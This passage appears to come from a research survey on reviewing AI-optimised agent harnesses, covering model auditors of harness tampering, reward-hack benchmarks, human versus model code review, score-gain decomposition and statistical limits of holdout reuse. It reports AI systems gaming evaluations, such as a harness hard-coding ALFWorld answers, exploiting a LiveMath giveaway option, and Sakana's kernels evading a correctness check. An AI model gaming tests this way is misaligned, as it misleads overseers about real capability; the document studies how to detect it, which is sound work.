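*EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for cheating on programming tasks, shows how to divide the work between automatic checks and people. Its more thorough procedure combines five model judges with extra tests that the agent has not seen and a check for edits to the test files. If any of these raises a flag, a person makes the final assessment. The check on test files is ordinary code, so it doesn't depend on a model's judgement. A reviewer of harness edits can check protected files in the same way and keep the model auditors for edits that require interpretation.

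### Naming what is wrong

The auditors were much worse at saying what was wrong with an edit than at finding it. In the localisation task, Opus had the best score for naming the function, at 53.3%, and Sol had the best score for naming the obligation, at 61.3%. The scoring counts every missed edit as a wrong name, which lowers these figures. But Luna found 74.9% of the harmful edits and named the function correctly for 40.2% of all harmful edits, so it was wrong about the function for nearly half of the edits it found.

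The categories themselves probably cause part of the difficulty, because people also disagree about them. For *hacktrace* (2026), a study of cheating during code generation, a human annotator labelled 305 records without seeing a model judge's labels. The two chose the same category 78.5% of the time. Many of their disagreements were between neighbouring categories, such as bypassing an evaluation and tampering with a test. About 39% of the cases in the dataset from *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) involve more than one type of cheating.

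A wrong label can lead a reviewer to fix the wrong part of the system. If an auditor calls an edit a recording fault when the real damage is in selection, the reviewer might correct the log and leave the selection rule unchanged. It is safer for the reviewer to use the auditor's line numbers to find the relevant code, then work out what the edit does from the code rather than the label.

### Do the results hold elsewhere?

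The auditor benchmark comes from one research group, and one model, Sol, wrote all of its planted edits. The test therefore omits kinds of tampering that Sol would not produce. Sol may also have done well as an auditor because the edits were its own. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) raises a related concern, that AI authors and reviewers built on related models may share failure modes. In a real run, if the proposer and the auditor come from the same model family, the auditor may accept an edit for the same reason that the proposer wrote it.

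Authorship alone can't explain Sol's advantage, because Claude Opus 5, a model from another company, came within three points of Sol's recall. *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) provides more evidence with HackBench, a benchmark of 169 transcripts of agents doing machine-learning research. Each transcript includes at least one command that games the agent's score. The model GLM-5.2 planted these commands in 128 of the transcripts, and the cheating in the other 41 occurred naturally. The auditor has to return the exact offending commands, and a typical transcript has one among 264 commands.

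Claude Opus 5 did best here, with a recall of 72.6%. On average, 69.7% of the commands it flagged were real offences. Sol's recall was 68.6%, but only 54.8% of its flags were correct. GLM-5.2 came last with a recall of 33.0%, even though it had planted most of the cheating.

HackBench tests auditors on transcripts of agents at work, not on edits to a harness, so its numbers are not directly comparable with those of Wang and colleagues. Every transcript also contains cheating, so the benchmark doesn't measure how often an auditor accuses an innocent agent. The researchers used Sol to search for the natural cases, so cheating that Sol tends to overlook is probably underrepresented. Still, two groups with different material and different seeding models both found that the best auditors miss a substantial share of the harm.

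### Edits that are simply wrong

An edit can damage a harness through an ordinary mistake that the available tests don't catch, and models are worse at finding these mistakes than at finding tampering. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, asked three Claude 5.5 models to review 90 AI-written repairs to Django, a Python framework for building websites. All 90 passed the benchmark's normal tests, but 55 were wrong by a stricter standard. The models could run the code and write their own tests.

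Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 45% of the wrong repairs at high effort, the setting that lets a model do the most work in this experiment, and 67% at low effort. The smaller Sonnet and Haiku models accepted 49% and 51% at high effort. False alarms were fairly rare, occurring in 27 of the 315 reviews of correct repairs (about 9%).

These models missed far more than the best auditors of harness tampering did, but they had a different task. Wang and colleagues asked whether an edit broke one of seven listed conditions, while Shen and colleagues asked whether a repair did everything a bug report required, which the reviewer had to work out from the report. For 32 of the 55 wrong repairs, the report may not require what the stricter test checks, so some of the supposed misses are open to dispute. Without those 32 repairs, high effort no longer has a clear advantage over low effort. Two of the three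 researchers work at Trust My Bot, whose product uses AI reviewers of this kind.

If a reviewer asks a model to check an edit only for tampering, a clean result doesn't mean that the edit works, because the reviewer hasn't asked about ordinary faults.

### How well do people do?

The closest thing to a human detection rate comes from *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez et al., 2024), in which 29 professional developers reviewed small programs with planted faults. Some reviews started from scratch and others from a review by ChatGPT (GPT-4). In both conditions, the developers found a median of 50% of the faults.

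ChatGPT's reviews did not improve the developers' results, even though they listed 42% of the faults on average. A developer who kept that list and found half of the remaining faults would have reached about 71%. Instead, the developers concentrated on the lines that ChatGPT had mentioned and found few other faults. Those who worked alone commented on 484 different lines between them, compared with 371 for those who started from ChatGPT's review. The help did not save time either. Reviews took 42 minutes on average without it and 56 minutes with it, a difference that was not statistically significant.

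In another condition, the developers received a supposedly automatic review that listed every planted fault. They usually kept all of them, and so found 100%. A better model would presumably bring people closer to this result. But the developers also kept most of ChatGPT's other comments, many about minor matters, so the experiment doesn't show that people are good at rejecting false alarms.

OpenAI's own experiment from the same period was more favourable to model help. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) had paid reviewers and models check ChatGPT-written code in which other contractors had planted subtle bugs. The models caught more of the planted bugs than the reviewers did, even though the reviewers spent a median of about 50 minutes on each example. Teams of a reviewer and a model caught about as many bugs as the model alone and reported fewer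 that didn't exist. The reviewers in these teams often deleted the model's comments and less often added new ones, so they contributed mainly by filtering the model's list, as Luna's 97 flags would require. McAleese and colleagues attribute the reviewers' poor results mainly to their short reviews, and then to gaps in their knowledge and the difficulty of the bugs.

Both experiments are old and used much weaker models than those Wang and colleagues tested. The code was short, and none of the planted faults was harness tampering. In Tufano's experiment, most were problems of structure or documentation rather than functional errors. The 50% figure is best read as evidence that experienced people miss a lot in programs of a few hundred lines, not as an estimate of how many harmful harness edits they would catch.

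People can agree on what counts as tampering when they know what to look for. The three software engineers who checked the cases for Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian reached an agreement score of 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. But they were confirming and labeling suspected cheating, which is much easier than noticing it in an unfamiliar change.

Telling reviewers that a model wrote the code may help a little. In *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code* (2024), developers who knew that the code came from a model did better on eight bugs than those who did not know, and equally well on three. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 32 practitioners, who looked longer at code with an AI label, up to 60% longer for complex code. Their eye movements did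 not suggest a more thorough inspection, and the researchers did not measure how many faults they found. Reviewers of an optimisation run already know that a model wrote the edits, so they already have any benefit the label would bring. Reviewers may also be paying less close attention than before, since Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, found fewer human review comments per line of code in leading open-source AI projects.

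People and models seem to notice different things. *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) compared ChatGPT-4 with human reviewers on 240 proposed code changes. The model suggested about 2.4 times as many improvements but raised only 10% of the issues that people raised. A current model would probably do better, but the result is a reason to use both kinds of review.

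Tufano and colleagues recommend that reviewers inspect the code themselves before they see the automatic review. This order matters if people tend to focus on the lines that a model has flagged. Inspecting the code first takes longer than checking flags, so a reviewer of harness edits might reserve it for changes to the code that runs, scores or selects versions, and start with the model's flags for the rest.

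## Can a reviewer tell a real improvement from an inflated score?

An optimisation run can return a harness whose score is misleadingly high even though it contains no tampering. The proposer may have built in a pattern that holds only in the benchmark's tasks. Or the new harness may try each task several times where the old one tried once, which uses more compute but can raise the score without a better design. A reviewer can often spot both problems by reading the edits, but can't tell from them how many points each one added.

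*Harness-Delta Attribution* (Ding, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to split the gain on the search set into overfitting, extra computation and a remainder that may be real improvement. In the runs analysed, overfitting made up more than half of the gain on average, though that average depends heavily on which benchmarks were included.

### Splitting a gain into three parts

The method (HDA) compares the scores of four harnesses. Two come from the run (the starting harness H₀ and the evolved harness H₁), and the analyst builds the other two.

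H₊ is the starting harness, H₀, given as much computation per task as the evolved harness, H₁, uses. If H₁ makes ten times as many model calls as H₀, the analyst might run H₀ ten times on each task and take a majority vote. If H₁ uses no more computation than H₀, H₊ is the same as H₀.

H₋ is the evolved harness with only its detected shortcuts disabled. Ding and colleagues count an edit as overfitting when it raises the score by exploiting a pattern specific to the benchmark or the search set, instead of making the agent better at the task. Some shortcuts are blatant, such as a table of stored answers or code that bypasses the model. Others are rules of thumb that fit how people built the benchmark, such as a threshold taken from its statistics.

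With S(H) as the average score on the search set, the three parts are

T = S(H₊) − S(H₀), the gain from extra computation

O = S(H₁) − S(H₋), the gain from overfitting

G = S(H₋) − S(H₊), the remainder

Adding the three terms cancels S(H₊) and S(H₋) and leaves the whole gain, S(H₁) − S(H₀). The procedure splits this gain only if a task-by-task comparison of H₀ and H₁ shows that it is statistically significant.

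One of the analysed runs used Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on 48 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of SWE-bench. The evolved harness solved 13 more tasks than the starting one, a gain of 27.1 percentage points. Ding and colleagues attribute 23% of the gain (three tasks) to overfitting and another 23% (three tasks) to extra computation, leaving 54% (seven tasks).

| Harness | Tasks solved, compared with H₀ | Part of the gain |
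|---|---|---|
| H₀, starting harness | 0 | |
| H₊, starting harness with more computation | +3 | T = 3 − 0 = 3 |
| H₋, evolved harness without the shortcut | +10 | G = 10 − 3 = 7 |
| H₁, evolved harness | +13 | O = 13 − 10 = 3 |

The shortcut was a warning from the harness to trim any repair that added 12 or more lines or deleted eight or more. The proposer had taken these limits from the search set, where correct repairs tend to be short. In another project, the same warning could lead an agent to shorten a repair that needs to be long. H₁ also made 1.44 times as many model calls as H₀, and giving H₀ three attempts per task instead of two recovered three tasks. The other seven came from edits such as a message that the agent's last command had not changed any file, which would be useful in any project.

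O is a lower bound because the analyst can disable only known shortcuts that can be removed without damaging the rest of the harness. Any shortcut left in H₋ inflates its score, which makes O too small and G too large by the same amount. G is therefore an upper bound on real improvement.

These bounds hold only if the analyst builds H₊ and H₋ properly. O comes out too large if disabling a shortcut also breaks something useful, and G comes out too small if H₊ is too strong. H₊ may be too strong in the SWE-bench example, because it gets credit for a task if any of its attempts succeeds, while an agent working on a real fault wouldn't know which attempt to submit. The significance test also covers only the whole gain, not its parts, and a part worth three tasks out of 48 could easily be noise.

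### Where a person has to approve the analysis

An AI agent does most of the HDA analysis by following written instructions, but it needs a person's approval at two points.

One comes when the agent has proposed how to measure computation and how to build H₊. The person decides whether to count model calls or tokens and how to combine repeated attempts, and these choices affect the result. In a run of AHE on CREATE, a benchmark that rewards many varied and creative answers, the evolved harness made an average of 2.46 model calls per item, against 1.04 for the starting harness. To match this, Ding and colleagues used three runs of the starting harness, or about 3.1 calls, and attributed 75% of the gain to extra computation. That figure is probably somewhat too high, because three runs gave H₊ about a quarter more calls than the evolved harness, though two runs would have given it too few.

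The other approval point comes when the agent has listed the shortcuts it found, with its evidence and the changes that would disable them. The person checks that each one is a shortcut and that the changes would remove nothing else. This is the harder judgement because it depends on what the agent is for. A rule that food is usually in the fridge is useful knowledge for an agent that will work in kitchens, but it is a shortcut if the benchmark is meant to measure how well the agent finds its way in an unfamiliar place.

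The person can't approve the removal of a shortcut that the agent never listed. In the tampering test by Wang, Zhang and Shao, even the best model auditors missed about one planted edit in seven, and we have no reason to expect perfect recall here. A reviewer should treat a large G as a reason to look further, not as proof of a real improvement.

### Most of the overfitting came from two benchmarks

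Ding and colleagues applied HDA to 25 settings, each a combination of an optimisation system, a benchmark and an executor. The systems were AHE; Meta-Harness, which rewrites harness code; and SkillOpt, which edits only a document of instructions. The 11 executors came from the Qwen and Claude families. The gain was significant in 21 settings. On average, overfitting accounted for 54% of the gain and extra computation for 14%, which leaves at most 32% for real improvement. Overfitting and extra computation together accounted for more than half of the gain in 14 of the 21 settings.

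The averages differ greatly between benchmarks. The table gives averages calculated from the published results for each setting with a significant gain.

| Benchmark | Significant gains | Overfitting | Extra computation | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks in a text simulation) | 6 of 6 | 89% | 0% | 11% |
| LiveMath (multiple-choice mathematics) | 7 of 7 | 83% | 7% | 10% |
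| CREATE (creative association) | 3 of 5 | 0% | 75% | 25% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 5 of 7 | 5% | 6% | 90% |

ALFWorld and LiveMath account for 13 of the 21 settings, and both contain regularities that a proposer can easily exploit. In the other eight settings, overfitting averages only 3%, so the 54% figure is not an estimate of how much of a typical run's gain is false. That share can range from none to all, and it is hard to predict from the size of the gain. AHE gained 48.6 points on LiveMath, all of it overfitting, while one Meta-Harness run gained 33.3 points on SWE-bench with no detected overfitting.

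The answers on CREATE did get better, but one evolved harness made 20 model calls per item. A user could have got much of its gain by calling the model more often with the starting harness, without an optimisation run or the review that a run requires. For one Qwen executor, the starting harness beat the evolved one when both used the same amount of computation.

### A perfect score without the model

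In ALFWorld, an agent uses text commands to move through a simulated house and complete tasks such as heating a tomato and putting it on a table. Meta-Harness, with Claude Opus 4.8 as the proposer, optimised a harness for a very small executor, Qwen3.5-0.8B. The harness grew from 66 lines of code to 503 and solved every game in the search set without ever calling Qwen.

The code matched each task description against fixed templates, looked up the object's likely locations in a table of 47 objects, and followed a stored recipe that used the fridge for cooling, the microwave for heating and the sink for cleaning. HDA attributes the whole gain to overfitting. The score of 100% does not measure what the small model can do as an agent.

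A held-out test did not expose this. Ding and colleagues deliberately made the held-out set different, using 120 new games that included a room and several types of task missing from the search set, and the harness still solved 93.3% of them. Both sets run in the same simulator, with the same objects and rules. The researchers suggest that the proposer may have already known this well-known benchmark and written that knowledge into the code, which would explain why the code covers tasks that never came up during the run.

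A reviewer could have caught this case by counting the model calls per task, without reading any of the 503 lines. That check would have failed for some of the larger executors, because their harnesses held similar knowledge in prompts and templates but still called the model. People read ALFWorld scores as evidence of planning ability, and this score isn't evidence of that, though the program might still suit someone who only wanted to win ALFWorld games, since it does so quickly and at no cost.

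### A held-out set with the same flaw

LiveMath asks multiple-choice questions about research-level mathematics. In 21 of the 35 search questions, one option states that another option is correct but that a stronger result can be proved. That option is the right answer every time. All three optimisation systems found the pattern. Meta-Harness wrote code that searches for the wording and returns that option, SkillOpt made the option the default choice in its instructions, and AHE added a rule about it to the system prompt.

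The same option appears in 53 of the 124 held-out questions, and there too it is always right. The harness that Meta-Harness produced for Qwen3.5-0.8B answered all 53 correctly, and 22 of the other 71 (31%). Its overall held-out score was therefore about 60%, mostly from a rule that involves no mathematics. A program that only chose this option would score 43%.

Held-out sets often come from the same dataset as the search set, so the two share authors, question style and flaws. Testing on such a held-out set shows whether a gain carries over to similar questions, but a gain from exploiting a shared flaw carries over too. A reviewer who knows about the flaw can score the questions that have it separately from those that don't, as Ding and colleagues did here, but a reviewer who is unaware of it needs tasks from a different source.

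Held-out tests still reveal a good deal of score inflation. Excluding ALFWorld, the held-out gain was smaller than the search-set gain in 13 of 15 settings, and less than half as large in eight. In four settings, the evolved harness did worse than the one it replaced.

The researchers also tried the common safeguard of choosing Meta-Harness's final version by its score on separate validation tasks. This raised the average held-out score by 8.5 points on SWE-bench but by only 0.8 on LiveMath, where the validation questions contain the same giveaway option. Across all 16 Meta-Harness settings, it helped in ten and hurt in six.

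### Better results on software repair

SWE-bench provides the best evidence that optimisation runs can produce real improvements. In all five settings with a significant gain, the remainder made up at least 54% of the gain, and in three it made up 100%. The run with Qwen3-30B solved 16 more of the 48 search tasks, and 94% of that gain is remainder. The run had added a guard to its harness against a general fault in how commands passed from the model to the system. The guard wasn't specific to SWE-bench, and a human engineer might well have added it too. The harnesses for the weaker executors in this group also improved on held-out tasks.

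However, two of the settings with a remainder of 100% did worse than the starting harness on the held-out tasks, despite gaining four and six tasks on the search set. A remainder of 100% means only that HDA found no shortcut or extra computation to subtract from the gain. Some of the gain may still be luck, because the run picks the best of many noisy scores and comparing that winner with the starting harness doesn't correct for the selection.

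### AHE's results in two papers

Lin and colleagues checked whether AHE had overfitted to Terminal-Bench 2. They ran the harness that AHE had evolved there with GPT-5.4, unchanged, on a different benchmark and with different models.

| Test of the evolved harness | Starting harness | AHE harness |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.4 | 75.2% | 75.6% |
| Terminal-Bench 2, DeepSeek V4 Flash | 51.7% | 61.8% |
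| Terminal-Bench 2, Qwen 3.6 Plus | 56.2% | 62.5% |
| Terminal-Bench 2, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 36.5% | 41.6% |

The 0.4-point difference on SWE-bench is about two tasks out of 500, which is not a detectable gain in success. But the agent used 12% fewer tokens, which would be a worthwhile saving if it holds up. The lower token use also rules out extra computation as an explanation for the result. Two other optimisation methods, evolved on the same tasks, made the agent slightly worse on SWE-bench and more expensive.

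The gains with other models are larger and harder to interpret. GPT-5.4 also gained 2.3 points at each of two other reasoning settings. But all of these tests used the same 89 tasks that AHE had optimised on. They show that the harness doesn't depend on how one particular model behaves, but it could still be fitted to the tasks, because a note about how to solve a particular task would help any model. The tests therefore don't establish Lin and colleagues' conclusion that the harness contains general engineering experience rather than tuning to the benchmark.

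Ding and colleagues ran AHE with a different model, Claude Opus 4.8, and optimised on each benchmark separately. All of the LiveMath gain was overfitting, three quarters of the CREATE gain came from extra computation, and the SWE-bench score did not change. These results don't contradict those of Lin and colleagues, because the model and tasks were different. Ding and colleagues did not apply HDA to Terminal-Bench 2, so their results don't show how much of AHE's 7.3-point gain there is real. Both papers found that AHE had little or no effect on a strong model's success rate on SWE-bench.

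### Giving the old harness the same budget

In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested how well the starting harness performs when it gets as many attempts at each task as an optimisation run makes. They gave each method five attempts per task on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a corrected version of the benchmark that AHE used, and averaged the results over Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini.

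| Method | No test results available | Test results available, solved at least once |
|---|---|---|
| Starting harness, five separate attempts | 72.3% | 82.0% |
| Starting harness, each attempt revising the last | 69.3% | 87.1% |
| AHE, one harness for all tasks | 67.4% | 79.0% |
| A harness rewritten for each task | 71.8% | 85.6% |

The starting harness succeeded on about 68% of single attempts. Without test results to learn from, AHE ended slightly below that. With test results, its selected harness averaged 69.7% for a single attempt. The higher figure of 79.0% counts a task as solved if any of the five attempts worked, and simply repeating attempts did better by that measure.

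This comparison is a little unfair to AHE. With a good harness, each later task takes only one attempt, while repetition takes five, and most users have no test for choosing which attempt to keep. But this advantage exists only if the harness helps on new tasks. Yike Wang and colleagues checked this by optimising on 45 tasks, using ten more to choose a version, and testing it on the remaining 34. The average score was 63.2% both before and after the run.

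With two runs on only 34 tasks, the experiment could have missed a true gain of a few points. It also used a reduced form of AHE that made one attempt per task in each round instead of two and omitted the agent that gathers outside material at the start. Wang and colleagues left that agent out because they think it imports solutions already fitted to the benchmark. Doubling the budget to ten attempts did not help, at least with Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 63.3% on the held-out tasks before the run and 63.0% after it.

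The same paper reports much better results on games. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games in which the agent must work out the rules itself. When the agent could rewrite its harness while playing, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 77.5 instead of 43.3, and GPT-5.6 Terra scored 38.2 instead of 21.1. Opus added about 11 tools to its harness per game and used them about 132 times.

However, the budget in these games was 2,000 moves, and writing and running tools doesn't count as a move, so some of the gain could come from extra computation of the kind that HDA would subtract. On another set of games, EdgeBench, both methods had the same 12 hours, and the gains were smaller, from 48.3 to 54.7 with Opus and from 45.9 to 49.8 with GPT-5.4. In both cases the agent fitted its harness to the game it was playing. This is sensible when the game is the job, but the scores don't show how well the harness would do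 elsewhere.

Before reading any edits, a reviewer can ask how the old harness scores with the same number of attempts as the new one. If it does as well, there may be no reason to accept hundreds of lines of new code.

### When outsiders checked the code

HDA and equal-budget comparisons both depend on the evaluator's scores being correct. If the system has learned to exploit a fault in the evaluator, those scores may be wrong, and somebody has to run the product again with a different check.

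In February 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that repeatedly rewrites GPU kernels to find the fastest correct version. Kernels are the small programs that do a neural network's arithmetic on Nvidia chips. The system's cycle of proposing, scoring and selecting changes was much like that of a system that edits its own harness, though it did not edit its own. Lange, Prasad and colleagues (2025) reported in *The AI CUDA Engineer* that one operation ran up to 381 times faster than in PyTorch, the standard software, and another up to 147 times faster. The median speed-up over all 250 tasks was only 1.34 times.

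Outsiders who analysed the published kernels could not confirm the speed-ups Sakana claimed. Halfacree (2025) reports in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* that the company had admitted by 24 February that its system had found a memory fault in the evaluation code that let it avoid the correctness check in a number of cases. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 401*, credits a Twitter user who had examined some of the kernels. Sakana apologised and promised a revised paper.

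The developers had already caught one form of cheating before the announcement. They threw out some early results because the system had reused the output of an earlier PyTorch run, but they missed another fault of this sort in their own evaluator.

In September, Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, showed how much such faults can inflate a score. They ran a new version of the system on 200 tasks from KernelBench, the usual benchmark for this work, and got an average speed-up of 3.13 times. When they excluded the tasks with exploitable flaws, the average fell to 1.49, so the system was still producing faster code, but most of the apparent improvement was gone. Some kernels had shown false speed-ups of 50 to 120 times.

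Their new evaluator runs each kernel with varied inputs and starting values, whereas KernelBench had used a single input configuration, and it measures speed in more than one way. KernelBench's developers have also revised their tests. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* lists the tricks they have seen, including kernels that do nothing, and adds a guide to checking whether a claimed speed-up is plausible.

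Outsiders could find the fault because Sakana had published the kernels themselves, about 30,000 in all. Rerunning them with Sakana's original evaluator would probably have produced the same false figures, so the check had to be independent, as well as the computer it ran on. A harness can be tested the same way by giving an outsider the stored version, the exact model and the tasks, and letting that person write the scoring code. It makes sense to check the most extreme scores first, since a 381-fold speed-up is more suspicious than a 1.34-fold one.

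## Why does a test score prove less after many iterations?

A score can be inflated even if the evaluator works perfectly and the run's edits contain no shortcuts. Every score includes some luck, and a run that keeps the highest of many scores tends to keep a lucky one. The proposer also designs each new version after seeing how earlier ones did on the same tasks, so its edits can come to fit those tasks in particular. Both effects grow with the number of iterations.

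### The best of many noisy scores

Suppose a run produces k versions of a harness that are all equally good, with a true score of μ. Version j then scores

Xⱼ = μ + s·Zⱼ

where s is the standard deviation of the noise and each Zⱼ is an independent draw from a standard normal distribution. The best score exceeds μ by s times the largest of the k draws.

If Φ(x) is the chance that one draw falls below x, the chance that all k draws fall below x is Φ(x)ᵏ. This equals one half at x = 1.50 for ten versions and x = 2.46 for 100, so those are the medians of the largest draw. The averages are slightly higher, so the best score is too high by an average of about 1.54s with ten versions and 2.51s with 100.

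If a test has 100 tasks and every version passes each one with probability 0.7, the standard deviation of a version's score is s = √(0.7 × 0.3 / 100), or about 4.6 percentage points. The best of ten versions will score about 77% on average and the best of 100 about 81.5%, even though every version's true score is 70%. Going from 100 versions to 1,000 adds only about three more points.

In practice, versions differ in quality, which makes luck less important. If true scores and test noise both follow normal distributions, with standard deviations σ and s, luck accounts on average for a share s²/(s² + σ²) of the winner's lead over the average version. That share is half when σ equals s and a fifth when σ is twice s. Early in a run, edits may fix large faults, and σ is high. Later, when only small improvements remain, luck can account for most of a new record.

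This arithmetic helps interpret results from earlier sections. The Darwin Gödel Machine started at 14% on 50 Polyglot tasks, where luck alone would lift the best of 100 equal versions by about 12 points. It gained 24 points, so some of the gain must be real. AHE made two attempts at each of 89 tasks over ten iterations, so s is at most 3.4 points, and luck alone would be expected to lift the best of ten equal versions by up to 5.3 points. AHE gained 7.3 points, which is much closer to what luck could produce.

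An edit with no effect also passes Self-Harness's acceptance rule by luck between a quarter and a third of the time, unless exact ties are very common. Zhang and colleagues repeat each evaluation and add up the passes, which makes a damaging edit less likely to be accepted. The repetition hardly helps against an edit with no effect, because the rule sets no minimum gain.

### Reducing the noise

If the executor attempts every task m times, s shrinks by a factor of √m. Four attempts per task would halve s, so the best of 100 versions in the example would look about 5.7 points too good instead of 11.5, but evaluation would take four times as much compute.

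Tasks of unequal difficulty also make a score less noisy than the simple formula suggests. With pᵢ as the chance of passing task i,

s = √[p₁(1 − p₁) + … + pₙ(1 − pₙ)] / n

A task that always passes or always fails adds nothing to this sum. Suppose that 60 of the 100 tasks always pass, 20 always fail and 20 each have a 50% chance of passing. The average is still 70%, but s falls to 2.2 points and the best of 100 versions is only about 5.6 points too high. A reviewer can find out which case applies by running the unchanged starting harness several times and measuring how much its score varies.

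Repeated attempts can't correct for the choice of tasks. If a version happens to suit these 100 tasks better than other tasks of the same kind, it will keep that advantage however often the executor repeats them. Only testing on more tasks, or different ones, would reveal the advantage.

### When the proposer has seen earlier results

The calculation above assumes that the scores don't affect which versions the run produces. In an optimisation run they do, because the proposer uses the results to write the next edit.

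*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) simulates an analyst who uses a holdout set both to build a classifier and to test it. The training and holdout sets each had 10,000 examples, with 10,000 random attributes per example and labels chosen by coin flip, so no classifier could be expected to beat 50% on new data. The analyst kept attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, then combined 500 of them into a classifier that scored over 63% on the holdout set. If the analyst had instead fixed 10,000 classifiers in advance and reported the best, its score would have been only about 52%.

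In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) studied the same problem in machine-learning competitions, where contestants submit many entries and see their scores on a public leaderboard. In the table, k is the number of entries, n is the number of test examples, and the error is the gap between the reported best score and the true one. The table omits constant factors.

| How contestants design entries | What the organiser reveals | Worst-case error |
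|---|---|---|
| All in advance | Every score | √(log k / n) |
| In response to earlier scores | Every score | At least √(k / n) |
| In response to earlier scores | A new score only if it beats the contestant's best by a margin η | (log(kn) / n)^(1/3) |

The last row shows the Ladder. If an entry fails to beat the old best score by η, the contestant sees the old best again, and so learns nothing from small chance differences. The organiser rounds any new score it releases to a multiple of η.

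Dwork and colleagues propose a different rule, Thresholdout, which lets the analyst use the training data freely but puts a program in front of the holdout set. If a score on the training data is close to the holdout score, the program returns the training score, so the analyst learns only that the two agree. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the holdout score with random noise added and deducts one from a budget B. It stops answering when the budget runs out. With probability at least 1 − β, every answer to m queries is within τ of the truth, as long as the analyst has overfitted fewer than B times and

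n ≥ C · [ln(m/β) / τ²] · min{B, √(B · ln(ln(m/β)/τ))}

where n is the size of the holdout set and C is a constant. The number of queries appears only inside logarithms, so the analyst can ask a great many, provided that few of them reveal overfitting.

These guarantees are of little direct use for a benchmark of 100 tasks. The constants in the Thresholdout proof require more than five million tasks to answer 100 queries within five points, at 95% confidence and with a budget of one. With 100 entries and 100 tasks, the Ladder's explicit bound allows an error of more than 70 points. Both methods work better in practice than their proofs guarantee. In the simulation, Thresholdout prevented the overfitting with much looser settings than the theory requires.

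### Do the reassuring results from older benchmarks carry over?

Contestants and researchers have reused test sets for years, and this has inflated scores less than it could have in the worst case. Blum and Hardt examined 1,785 entries from 200 teams in a photo-quality competition on the platform Kaggle. The public leaderboard used 3,600 examples and the final ranking used another 8,400. The 50 leading entries scored slightly worse on the public leaderboard than in the final ranking, but the difference was within normal chance variation.

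Two larger studies in 2019 had similar results. Recht and colleagues built new test sets for two standard image benchmarks and found that models scored lower on them but ranked in nearly the same order. Roelofs and colleagues found little overfitting across more than 100 Kaggle competitions.

Blum and Hardt suggest a reason for such results. If people use the test set only to check whether their latest attempt scores well above their previous best, they are in effect following the Ladder's rule.

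Dwork and colleagues show that after a tester has revealed b bits of information, the chance of a misleading result can be up to 2ᵇ times what it would be on fresh data. For 100 fresh tasks, a standard bound puts the chance that a score is ten points too high at no more than 13.5%. Three bits multiply that bound by eight, which takes it above 100%, so it no longer guarantees anything. A single exact score out of 100 can reveal more than six bits. A proposer that reads full traces learns much more, because traces also show what each task required and where the agent failed.

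The test sets are also far smaller, with dozens of tasks instead of thousands of examples. But the worst case assumes someone who exploits the feedback as fully as possible, while much of what a proposer learns from a trace, such as the fact that a tool crashes on long files, is useful on other tasks. Even so, the direct evidence from harness runs is less reassuring than the Kaggle data. In the Terminal-Bench experiment by Wang and colleagues, the average score on unseen tasks did not change, though the experiment was too small to distinguish adaptation from lucky selection.

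### Keeping tasks away from the run

The simplest remedy is to hold out a set of tasks that nobody touches until the run is over, and then to test on it once. The final harness can't have adapted to those tasks, so ordinary statistics apply. If the starting and final harnesses get different results on 20% of tasks, the gain measured on 100 tasks has a 95% margin of error of about nine percentage points. Narrowing that to five points takes about 300 tasks.

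A reviewer can easily end up using the set more than once. If they see a disappointing result, send the run back for more iterations and test again on the same tasks, those tasks have started to influence the run. The "held-out" tasks in Self-Harness influenced its runs in the same way. On Terminal-Bench, its harness for the model MiniMax M2.5 gained 21 percentage points on those tasks but only seven on the tasks whose traces the proposer read. The percentages are consistent with a set of just 21 held-out tasks, with two attempts each, so the larger gain amounts to nine more successes in 42 attempts.

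A final test also comes too late to stop a bad edit at iteration 10 from affecting the next 90 iterations. Testing every iteration without reusing tasks would require 10,000 tasks for a run of 100 iterations with 100 tasks each, and Terminal-Bench has 89.

Even if each edit is tested on fresh tasks, a run that tests many useless edits is likely to accept some by chance. If it tests 100 useless edits and each has a 5% chance of passing, it will accept about five, and the chance that it accepts none is below 1%.

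### One error budget for the whole run

Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, propose to limit the risk for a run as a whole. Their design replaces the proof that Schmidhuber's Gödel machine required with a statistical test, and all the tests share one error budget δ. The k-th test may accept a useless edit with probability at most

αₖ = δ / [k(k + 1)]

These shares add up to no more than δ, however long the run continues. If δ is 5%, the run has at most a 5% chance of ever accepting an edit that brings no improvement. In one of the paper's simulations, a rule without such a budget accepted any edit that looked better on eight sampled tasks, and 76.5% of runs accepted at least one useless edit within 40 rounds.

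The price is evidence. The first test gets a share of 2.5% and the hundredth gets about 0.0005%. For one standard test, Wu and colleagues give a number of fresh tasks that is enough to detect a true gain g with at most a chance ω of missing it:

n > (2/g²) · (√ln(1/αₖ) + √ln(1/ω))²

Detecting a five-point gain with a 20% chance of missing it takes about 8,100 tasks in the first test and 18,200 in the hundredth. More efficient tests need fewer, but few agent benchmarks have nearly that many.

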